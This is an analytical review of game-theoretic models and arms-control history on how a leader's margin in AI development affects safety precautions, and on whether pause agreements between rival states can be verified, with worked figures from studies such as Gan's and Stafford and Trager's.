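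OpenAI has promised to announce any reduction in its safeguards, which would give researchers a dated case to study if it ever made one. Anthropic's promises will be harder for outsiders to check, because they depend on what the company believes about its lead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies.

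## How large a lead lets an agreement between rival states hold?

A company can adjust its precautions to its lead on its own, but two states that agree to hold back depend on each other, because whichever cheats first may build a lead that the other cannot close. A large gap gives the leader more time to notice a secret advance and respond, but a leader that is too far ahead has little reason to offer its rival anything. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through an example in which a state needs about seven months to respond to cheating. A six-month lead initially gives the leader more than seven months, because a laggard that has been copying the leader slows down as it catches up. After about a year and a half of growth in computing power, the leader has less than seven months to respond and the agreement fails.

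### A deal that keeps the laggard out of the race

In a preliminary 2022 draft on trading discoveries for restraint, Stafford and Trager model two states that do AI research. Every discovery brings an immediate economic benefit, and a discovery at the frontier may turn out to be *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that ends the race, rewards the first state to reach it and harms the other. Neither state knows how many discoveries reaching it will take. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

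Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does research, both states race from then on. The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gains a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

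In the researchers' illustration, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period. Each discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. Winning is worth 1 in every later period, and losing carries a penalty of 4. Solving the model with these values gives the following results, in units of the cost of one period of research.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal |
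|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

The leader weighs handing over an old discovery against withholding it and starting a race. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, since it would win about a third of the time. A leader three discoveries ahead also prefers to race, because it would probably win and could keep its discoveries to itself. Both states prefer the agreement only when the gap is two discoveries, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

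Higher stakes can make an agreement possible. If the penalty for losing were 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at any gap because it would have much less to lose in a race.

The upper limit on the gap depends on how much each discovery is worth by itself. In the illustration, a discovery brings a total benefit of 0.9 per period, which the two states split if both have it. That is enough to keep a laggard researching even when it has no hope of winning. By the same calculation, a large enough gap would prevent a race if the benefit were below 0.5. Below about 0.33, a very distant laggard would give up. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, it would continue, but the leader would share discoveries with it to avoid the accidents that its research would cause. Above 0.5, a leader that is far ahead keeps its discoveries and the race goes on.

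This model measures the gap as a number of discoveries, and its periods have no fixed length, so the results can't be converted into months.

### Why not simply pay the laggard?

A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments fail because the leader continues its research while the laggard stands still, so the gap widens and a race becomes less of a threat to the leader. The most the leader is willing to pay falls, and it can stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to race. A laggard that foresees this would start racing while it still had a chance, and a leader that expects this would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, back to the first, so the two never make the deal.

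Sharing discoveries lets an agreement hold because each transfer keeps the laggard close enough to race, and the laggard's threat to resume racing makes the leader keep its word.

In Stafford and Trager's calculations, sharing works and payment fails when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. Quick discoveries let the laggard predict when the payments will end. If discoveries are rare, payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard. In some other cases, payment works and sharing fails.

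### Cheating that the other side cannot see

So far each state can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also solve two versions in which one state cannot.

In one version, the laggard can do research in secret. It risks little, because it still receives the leader's discoveries if its own research goes badly. But it cannot make much use of its own discoveries without revealing the research, and an accident would also reveal it and end the deal. In numerical calculations, the laggard gains by cheating at some parameter values, so the leader refuses the deal from the start. At others it does not, for instance when the breakthrough is likely to take a long time or when accidents are likely or severe.

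In this version, accidents reveal secret tests instead of inspectors, and the researchers assume that secret tests cause as many accidents as open ones. They accept that real secret tests would probably be smaller and safer. But they argue that the lagging state would sometimes stay out of the race even if nobody could detect its secret tests, because the shared discoveries save it the cost of its own research.

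In the other version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the two states agree that the leader will share one discovery every few periods. The lead grows and shrinks by chance, and if it disappears, the leader has nothing to share when the next transfer is due. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the agreement collapses. The agreement can still be worth making if the chance and the benefit of each discovery are moderate and the breakthrough is probably far away.

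These calculations show that a deal can survive when one side has no monitoring. They don't show how often it would, and in each version only one state's actions are hidden. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating, which they think would be hard to hide because it would require a lot of hiring and equipment.

### Was the nuclear treaty a deal of this kind?

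The researchers' main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between those that had them and those that didn't. In 1958, American intelligence had judged several of these objecting countries capable of building a weapon within a decade. The UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968, after negotiators added promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology.

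Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here. In their view, the nuclear powers made concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, and most other countries accepted the concessions because they were not too close to one. The political scientist Dane Swango, whose work they discuss, denies that the treaty was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it also shared technology with some countries that stayed outside it.

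The example also differs from the model in how sharing affects the gap. In the model, the leader keeps advancing, so sharing old discoveries leaves the laggard as far behind as before. The nuclear powers had already built the bomb, so civilian nuclear help could bring other countries closer to a fixed target. Some studies the researchers cite found that countries receiving such help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

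### How a frozen gap can give less and less time

In that model, a laggard's chance of making a discovery never changes, so a deal that works now will keep working. Gan, who also built the model of three racing labs, studies an agreement under which both states stop improving their AI while their stocks of computer chips keep growing.

The paper tests Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that several of Gan's inputs come from. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months and starts earlier, at the beginning of the takeoff period in the three-lab model.

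A leader could also pause alone, but not for long. In Gan's example, a laggard six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, rather than the six it would need at its original speed. The laggard initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from *diffusion*, or learning from what the leader has already done. As it gets closer, there is less left to learn, and it has to rely on its own slower research. In a simpler version of the model, where research speeds are constant, the laggard closes only about 70 per cent of the gap in the first six months.

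Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments in Lifland and colleagues' proposals for pacing American AI, then worked out how much diffusion would fit them. Data from Epoch AI, a research group, support the size of the lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That comparison does not show how long a leader would stay in front if it stopped.

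If both states pause, the gap in capability stays fixed and the pause can last longer than 12 months. In Gan's simulation, the probability of disaster is 80 per cent in a race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27 per cent if both do. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7 per cent. These figures assume that when one state completes the technology, the danger from the other state's programme ends. If the laggard's programme instead continues until it is complete, the probability is still 79 per cent even with the 24-month pause.

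The *response window* is the time the leader has to act after the laggard starts to cheat. It equals the catch-up time, less any time the leader needs to restart. Computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's other model, and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every 12 months. A laggard that starts cheating a year into the pause faces the same gap as on the first day, but its research starts out twice as fast. Diffusion does not speed up, so the catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.6. If the laggard starts cheating two years into the pause, the catch-up time is 5.7 months.

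During the pause, the danger grows from the two states' chips, which either state could use for secret research at any time. Inspectors who compared the states' best models would see no change.

### What does it cost to deter cheating?

Gan gives each state four possible outcomes and assumes the same payoffs for both.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
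| Cooperation: both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 1.0 |
| Left behind: its rival advances while it waits | 0.6 |

The model assumes that survival is worth 1 to a state and control of the technology another 4. Each state expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The probability of disaster is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. Developing the technology reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each state's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race.

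Without monitoring, this is a Prisoners' Dilemma, so both states would advance. The states could instead pay for inspections that may find a secret programme. If inspectors find one within the response window, the rival restarts its own research and both states get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the rival would get only 0.6 by waiting.

A state that cheats therefore gets 3.2 if it is not discovered within the window and 1.0 if it is, compared with 2.5 for complying. Cheating stops being worthwhile on average when the chance of discovery within the window reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

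Discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate that depends on how much the states spend on monitoring. If the rate is m per month and the window is w months, the chance of a discovery within the window is 1 − exp(−mw). The 32 per cent chance needed for deterrence takes a rate of about 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Each unit of m costs each state 27, so deterrence costs each of them about 10.3/w.

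Neither state will spend more on monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. So the agreement needs 10.3/w to be no more than 1.5, which makes the shortest workable window 6.89 months. With breakout worth T, cooperation C and a race R, and with monitoring costing k per unit, the general condition is

(k/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] ≤ C − R

and both states have to meet it.

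The table applies this condition as the pause goes on.

| Months into the pause | Laggard's catch-up time (months) | Cost of deterrence to each state | What is left of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating but would cost more than the agreement is worth, so both states would rather race. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

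If monitoring cost half as much, the states would need a window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation would be possible until month 31.8. Only about four months of the 36-month pause would then remain, so the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up, and Gan's game would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would need 13.8 months, and the agreement could not start.

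Even with deterrence in this sense, a state that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68 per cent of the time, and at the start of the pause inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme. To cut the chance of an undetected breakout to 10 per cent with a 12-month window, each state would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Arms-control officials traditionally ask for *adequate verification*, or detection of important violations in time to respond, and might well find Gan's standard too weak.

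Monitoring that meets the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for both states to race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that watch each other.

### How large a lead is enough against a stronger rival?

In the main example, the laggard's own research is no faster than 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow, and the laggard keeps up mainly through diffusion. Gan also considers laggards that are six months behind but rely more on their own research. If diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the laggard's initial progress instead of 81 per cent, the laggard catches a halted leader in 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5.

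A laggard with as much computing power as the leader, and no need for diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than the leader's six-month lead, because the leader made the same progress with fewer chips than the laggard has now. Deterring such a rival takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at the assumed cost no agreement is possible. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow an agreement to start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

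The same formula gives the lead needed for a long enough window at the start of a pause, if the laggard learns nothing more from the leader.

| Laggard's computing power compared with the leader's | Lead needed for an agreement to start |
|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months |
| Half | 7.3 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months |

A leader would need a lead of only about three months over a rival with a ninth of its computing power, roughly Parrack's estimate of China's position. A rival that also copied the leader would close the gap sooner, so the real requirement would be higher.

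When the rivals are exactly level, a state that cheats is ahead as soon as it begins, so there is no catch-up time to measure. Whether an agreement holds then depends on how far ahead the cheat must get before its lead is decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the assumed cost of monitoring. If the cheat needs 12 months of progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it must complete the full 18-month takeoff, cooperation lasts until month 22.8.

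A wider gap always gives more time in these calculations, but it might also improve the leader's prospects in a race, and part of the extra time would then be lost. Gan keeps the share of control that each state expects from a contested race independent of the gap. If the leader expected 55 per cent instead of half, the laggard would have less to gain from the agreement and would be more tempted to break out, so cooperation would end at month 10.8. At 60 per cent it would end at month 2.9.

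This problem concerns whether the laggard is willing to sign. In Stafford and Trager's model, a wide gap makes the leader unwilling to sign. In Gan's example, the leader's interest does not fall as its lead grows, because the value of cooperation to the leader is held constant.

### Which numbers did Gan choose?

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control. The cost of monitoring is also invented, and the model's dates change a lot when these inputs change.

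| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The agreement also requires equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The full-speed takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Equal safety research makes cooperation safer without making a breakout safer. In the simulation, it lowers the probability of disaster in a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so each state will pay more for monitoring and has less reason to cheat.

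In Gan's model, faster growth in computing power shortens the agreement, and without growth the window would not shrink. A limit on new chips would therefore directly slow the shrinking, but Gan treats the growth as fixed and does not model such a limit.

The laggard also needs time to respond if the leader cheats, and Gan assumes this window stays at 12 months for the entire pause. But the leader's chips are multiplying too. If a leader's breakout becomes decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, this window shrinks faster than the laggard's and the agreement fails at month 12.4. If the leader has to complete the technology before its breakout is decisive, the agreement still fails at month 18.9.

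The game's assumption that a breakout is decisive once the laggard passes the halted leader is also open to question. In Gan's own simulation, a laggard that cheats from the first day and goes undetected still loses the race. The leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and completes the technology first, at month 39.6, because the laggard has only 13 per cent of the leader's research speed and can no longer learn from the leader after overtaking it. How quickly the laggard can break out therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it for a military advantage before its rival recovered.

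The game assumes much lower risks of disaster than the simulation does. When Gan uses the simulated risks, 2.3 per cent for a full pause and 80 per cent for a race, the threat to restart the race can't support the agreement at first. A state that caught its rival cheating would rather let it win, because restarting would probably end in disaster for both. After about six months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation would be possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

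The agreement still fails if the technology is less dangerous. When full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth much less. Cooperation then fails at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Gan also assumes that the states decide only once during the pause, at a given review date, with no renewal or renegotiation. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and both governments know exactly how capable the other's AI is. The cost of monitoring includes resources but not the secrets that inspections might reveal. Repeated reviews could make cooperation easier, as repeated games often do, while false alarms and uncertainty would probably make it harder. Gan also ignores discounting and the chance of a disaster before the game ends. Both would weaken the threat of late discovery as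 a deterrent to cheating, so the states would need more monitoring than the example suggests.

### How far ahead can a cheat get before its rival responds?

An agreement can also last longer if a state gains less by violating it. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with a secure processor that could either prove what the chip had computed or block forbidden computations. They use a simple game to compare how well the two kinds of chip would support an agreement between two powers.

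In their game, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning a race safely is worth more, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. A side that cheats first starts a race and gains a better than even chance of winning it. It has no reason to cheat if

(value of winning) × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × (chance of winning after cheating first) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as a cheat would win no more than about 74 per cent of the time. The limit falls to about 56 per cent if winning is worth 2, which is barely better than a coin toss. If winning is worth 1.5, any chance of catastrophe above a third makes cheating unattractive even to a side that is sure to win. (The paper prints this second threshold as two thirds, but its own inequality gives one third.)

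Aarne and Petrie do not say how large a lead corresponds to a 74 per cent chance. In Stafford and Trager's illustrative race, a state one discovery ahead wins 65 per cent of the time, and a state two discoveries ahead wins 76 per cent. As a rough guide, then, a cheat would have to get nearly two discoveries ahead before its rival reacted to have a 74 per cent chance. How far ahead it gets depends on how quickly the rival finds out. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer deployment lag gives a cheating firm a longer-lasting lead.

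Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe may make the agreement look more stable than it is. This assumption corresponds to the maximum enmity of 1 in the 2013 model. If losing to a rival that builds the technology safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a state that cheated would have less to lose if it failed, and the limit would drop from 74 to about 68 per cent.

The same reasoning explains when a leader would join an agreement. At the values above, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it, but it would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to persuade a reluctant leader to join. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader instead gives something up to keep the laggard out of the race.

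Aarne and Petrie argue that chips that prevent violations could make an agreement less stable than chips that only report them. If one state secretly found a way around the restrictions, its rival's chips would still obey them. The rival would need time to disable the restrictions after discovering the cheating, and the cheat could build a long lead in the meantime. With chips that only report, the rival could start racing as soon as it learned of the violation. By Gan's figures, a two-month delay in restarting brings the end of cooperation forward by eight months.

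Reporting chips leave all the computing power available for forbidden work, so if the agreement broke down, both sides could begin a very fast race at once. If a few hours of unrestricted computing were enough for a decisive advantage, no response would come in time, and chips with built-in rules would be more stable. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible that a few hours would be enough. Gan's results also suggest that there would be time to respond, but less of it the longer a pause lasts. Between states with equal computing power and a six-month gap, the response window two years into a pause is about five weeks.

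## Do results about developers carry over to verification between states?

Results about developers carry over only in part. Race models show how much safety a leader gives up to stay ahead of a rival that is openly competing. An agreement between states depends on how far a rival could get by cheating undetected without gaining a decisive advantage. A larger lead usually helps with both, but a state cannot work out how much cheating it could tolerate from a race model alone. It also needs to know how fast a secret programme would advance, how soon inspectors would find it, how long a response would take and how far behind the state itself could safely fall. Several of the models' assumptions also fit states badly.

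### From a safety level to a margin for cheating

Suppose a state leads by six months, full precautions would delay it by a year, and its rival's enmity, e, is 0.5. The gap, Δ, is then 0.5, so Δ/e is 1 and the leader can take every precaution under the 2013 rule. The rule does not account for dates, secret programmes or inspectors.

Now suppose the two states agree to pause and the laggard secretly carries on. The leader is safe if it can find out and respond before the laggard has used up the lead and built a decisive advantage of its own:

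longest safe detection delay = (lead + deficit the leader can survive) ÷ speed of the secret programme − time needed to respond

The lead and the deficit are measured in months of the leader's normal progress. Suppose the leader could fall two months behind without lasting harm, the secret programme moves at the leader's normal speed, and a response takes three months. Inspectors then have five months to find the programme. If the laggard has gathered enough chips for the programme to move twice as fast, inspectors have one month. If, at that speed, the response also takes five months, no inspection would be quick enough.

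Two equal developers in the 2013 model take no precautions, but two equal states can still keep an agreement if each could survive falling behind. If each could survive falling eight months behind, they would have five months to detect cheating, the same as the leader in the example.

Nuclear arms control relied on reserves of this kind more than on a lead. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. According to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2010), each country would still have a survivable deterrent if the other broke the treaty and deployed hundreds more. In 2002, US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it. He added that the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's, so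 cheating would not have required a response.

The formula shows whether a discovery would come in time to matter, but the rival's temptation to cheat depends on payoffs. In Gan's example, about a 32 per cent chance of discovery was enough to deter the rival.

### What counts as adequate verification

President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the American delegation at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), according to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 1977 Congress passed a law requiring "adequate verification" of arms control agreements. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

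Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk early enough for the United States to respond effectively. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, defended this standard at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings on the SALT II treaty in July 1979, which Congressional Research Service (1982) cites for the standard. Brown argued that the Soviet Union was in a "double bind" because it could hide only cheating too small to matter, and anything larger would be detected in time.

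Brown's argument depended on weapons taking a long time to build. In April 1979, after the United States lost two listening posts in Iran, he said the country would need about a year to regain its ability to verify a new treaty adequately. The New York Times reported that he thought this gap would not be decisive, because the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete a programme that might violate the treaty.

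In Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), two Ohio State University researchers, writing for a mock Senate hearing, define adequate verification as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. A new missile took at least ten years to go through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States could watch every stage except research. Even if it had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing a programme at each of the other four stages, it would miss the programme entirely about 6 per cent of the time.

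The double bind is weaker for AI. A state that already owns the computer chips needs no new factory, test range or missile silo to train a forbidden model. If the programme risked discovery only once, with the same 50 per cent chance of being found, it would go undetected half the time, and it could also finish in months.

The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that officials also wanted to detect violations that carried no military risk, because ignoring them was politically damaging. At the 1988 Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the arms control adviser Paul Nitze defined the new standard as detecting any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side its benefit (quoted in Hafemeister,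 *Presidential Report to the Congress*). Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition at the 1992 hearings on the START treaty and added that monitoring should reveal patterns of marginal violations. Woolf concludes that the two standards were quite similar in practice.

The INF Treaty shows how much cheating an agreement can survive. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. The US government listed six violations, such as two missiles left at a base after they should have been removed. Hafemeister, a physicist who had advised the Senate committee, judged that none of the violations was militarily significant. In early 1990, more than two years after the treaty was signed, the United States learned that three Eastern European countries had a total of 72 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, about 4 per cent of the number the Soviet Union destroyed. American officials accused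 the Soviet Union of bad faith and pressed for the missiles' destruction, but they judged that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

Detecting a violation does not help if no response follows. Woolf reports that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought the United States would lack the military means or the political will to respond to Soviet violations. Without a response, the response time in the formula is infinite, so no lead is long enough.

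There is also no agreed level of detection that counts as adequate. According to the SIPRI study, there is no objective way to say whether a state considering a secret nuclear test would need to face a 90 per cent chance of detection to be deterred, or only 30 per cent, because this depends on how hostile the states are and what a successful test would gain. The study calls game theory "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because of its simplifying assumptions. This criticism is more damaging to results that depend on payoffs, such as Gan's 32 per cent, than to the timing formula, because governments can estimate how long an inspection takes but nobody can measure what control of a technology is worth to a state.

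### Which assumptions fit states?

The table shows what I infer about six assumptions that most race models make. "More" means that a lead of a given size protects the leader better if the assumption is false.

| Assumption | In a race | Under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each state is a single decision-maker | Less | Less |
| Everyone's capability is known | More if the lead is narrow, less if it is wide | Less |
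| One number measures capability | Less | Less |
| A disaster is worse than losing | Less | Less |
| The winner takes everything | More | More |
| Safety slows a developer down | More | Less |

A national lead usually belongs to one company, which may have a closer rival at home. Suppose an American company leads a Chinese one by 0.5 and another American one by 0.1, and that enmity between each pair is 0.5. Its safety level is then 0.2, although the lead over the Chinese company alone would allow full safety. The company can use the national lead for precautions only if the government also restrains the domestic race. Divided government slows a state's response to cheating on an agreement, and can also stop it from committing to one at all, as when the United States signed SALT II but never ratified it.

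Emery-Xu and colleagues think rivals in real races are unlikely to know each other's capabilities, citing the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme. In the 2013 model, secrecy can make a close race safer. Under an agreement, however, a cautious state must plan for the smallest lead it might have. If the leader in the earlier example thinks it is six months ahead but may be only three, the longest detection delay it can safely accept falls from five months to two.

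States also compete in several fields at once, including models, chips, factories and cyberweapons. A state that is behind can concentrate on the field where it is closest to the leader, so the leader's protection depends on its smallest lead in any field that could be decisive.

Some governments might fear conquest more than a disaster that harmed everyone. If the laggard is such a government, the leader in the 2013 model can take fewer precautions and still win. The laggard is also harder to deter from breaking an agreement, because the prospect of a dangerous race frightens it less.

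Researchers disagree about whether the winner would take everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If the sceptics are right, losing does less harm, so enmity is lower and the same lead allows more safety. But a state would also need its lead less, because it could survive a longer deficit. In the earlier example, raising that deficit from two months to eight extends the safe detection delay from five months to 11.

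If precautions slow developers less than the models assume, a lead improves safety more in a race, but the same fact may weaken an agreement between states. States that pause AI development would probably continue safety research, as they do in Gan's model. If that research also made AI more capable, a state could advance under cover of permitted work, and inspectors would find this hard to detect.

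### What inspections reveal

Without inspections, military planners tend to assume the worst. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) argues that verification lowers both sides' worst-case estimates of each other's forces, which can rise without it. Fear of a rival that doesn't exist can also start a race. In 1947 Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

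But inspections can also reveal that a rival is close. In a race, that news leads both sides to cut precautions. It can also weaken an agreement. If inspectors find that the laggard in the earlier example is one month behind instead of six, the leader's safe detection delay falls from five months to zero, and the leader may want to leave the agreement even though its rival has complied.

States could try to check compliance without measuring capability, for example with Aarne and Petrie's proposed chips that prove what they have computed. Experience with missiles suggests that checking compliance is hard to separate from measuring capability. Under SALT II, each side could record the radio data that the other's missiles sent during test flights. These data helped establish how much weight a missile could carry, which the treaty limited. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, they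 also helped estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit and which military planners wanted to know. The Soviet Union had begun encrypting the data in the mid-1970s.

Evidence of compliance may not reassure a suspicious state. SIPRI's study of verification describes a scheme in which a state moves its missiles among a much larger number of shelters and opens some at random for satellites to inspect. Suppose a treaty allows 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters, and the state opens 460. Inspectors should see about 20 missiles if it complies and about 24 if it has secretly built 40 extra. Either count could vary by about four by chance, so a count of 22 fits both cases, and a government would interpret it according to whether it already trusted the other state. According to the same study, during the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, John Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor took the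 lack of evidence of a large Soviet deployment as a sign that one was imminent.

### When openness is itself a danger

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse inspections because of what else the inspectors would learn. In their model, one state may secretly build weapons and another watches it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it fails, the watching state still notices it with probability τ. Let G be what the arming state gains from success, compared with being caught, and S what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. If periods are short enough to ignore discounting, a deal without inspections can hold when

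(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left-hand side is the chance that cheating is discovered, multiplied by the most the arming state could lose as a result. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 10, k is 0.2 and S is 2. The temptation is 0.8, so the watching state must notice at least a third of failed attempts for the deal to hold. If it notices only 10 per cent with spies and satellites, the left-hand side is 0.38 and the deal fails. Inspections that raised detection to 50 per cent would bring the left-hand side to 1.1, and the deal would hold.

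But inspectors may also learn where weapons are, how well they are defended and whom to recruit as spies. Suppose this knowledge makes attacking worth 3 more to the inspecting state. That state would then keep the deal only if the deal gave it 3 more too. Avoiding conflict saves only 2 in total, so the other state would do better to refuse inspections.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited large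 warships, which states could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal is a clear example. It would have let the United States and the Soviet Union survey each other's territory from the air to ease fears of surprise attack. According to SIPRI's study, the United States then had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where they were. The flights would have supplied that information, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

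Intrusive inspections are still possible when they pose only a mild danger to the inspected state. Under the INF and START treaties, each side inspected the other's bases. Earlier writers on arms control put more weight on domestic politics, and the SIPRI study suggests that governments sometimes called treaties unverifiable because they did not want them. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy mainly because inspections strict enough to reassure them are dangerous to the other side. They can point to records showing that this trade-off between reassurance and security came up in virtually every Cold War negotiation.

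An inspector might see how a company trains its models, or find weaknesses that would help someone steal them. Gan's game leaves out this risk. By a rough calculation with the same equations, if inspections doubled the rate at which the laggard learns from the leader, the catch-up time at the start of a pause would fall from 12 months to about nine, and cooperation would fail around month 11 instead of month 19.

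### Can anyone measure a national lead?

Estimates from late 2026 vary with what they measure. On 3 December, the best *open-weight* model, meaning one that anyone can download, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from general benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

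The size of the lead matters for an agreement because it affects how long inspectors have to detect cheating. If the leader can survive falling two months behind, needs three months to respond, and faces a secret programme moving at the leader's normal speed, a three-month lead gives inspectors two months to detect cheating, while a lead of six and a half months gives them five and a half.

These figures also compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Raschka calculates that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed models. Comparing only open-weight models would therefore put China about three months ahead.

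Companies also keep their strongest models private, so the true gap depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model:

true gap = public gap + leader's delay − laggard's delay

If the public gap is three months, and the leader holds its models back for four months while the laggard holds its models back for one, the true gap is six months. If the delays are reversed, the true gap is zero. Outsiders seldom know either delay, and a company can change its own at any time. Outside evaluators working inside a company, as Anthropic has promised to allow, could measure its delay, but a rival state would have to trust their reports.

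A state that wanted to cheat during a pause would stop releasing its best models. Public benchmarks would then show a stable gap while the real gap was shrinking, which is when the leader would most need to know its true lead.

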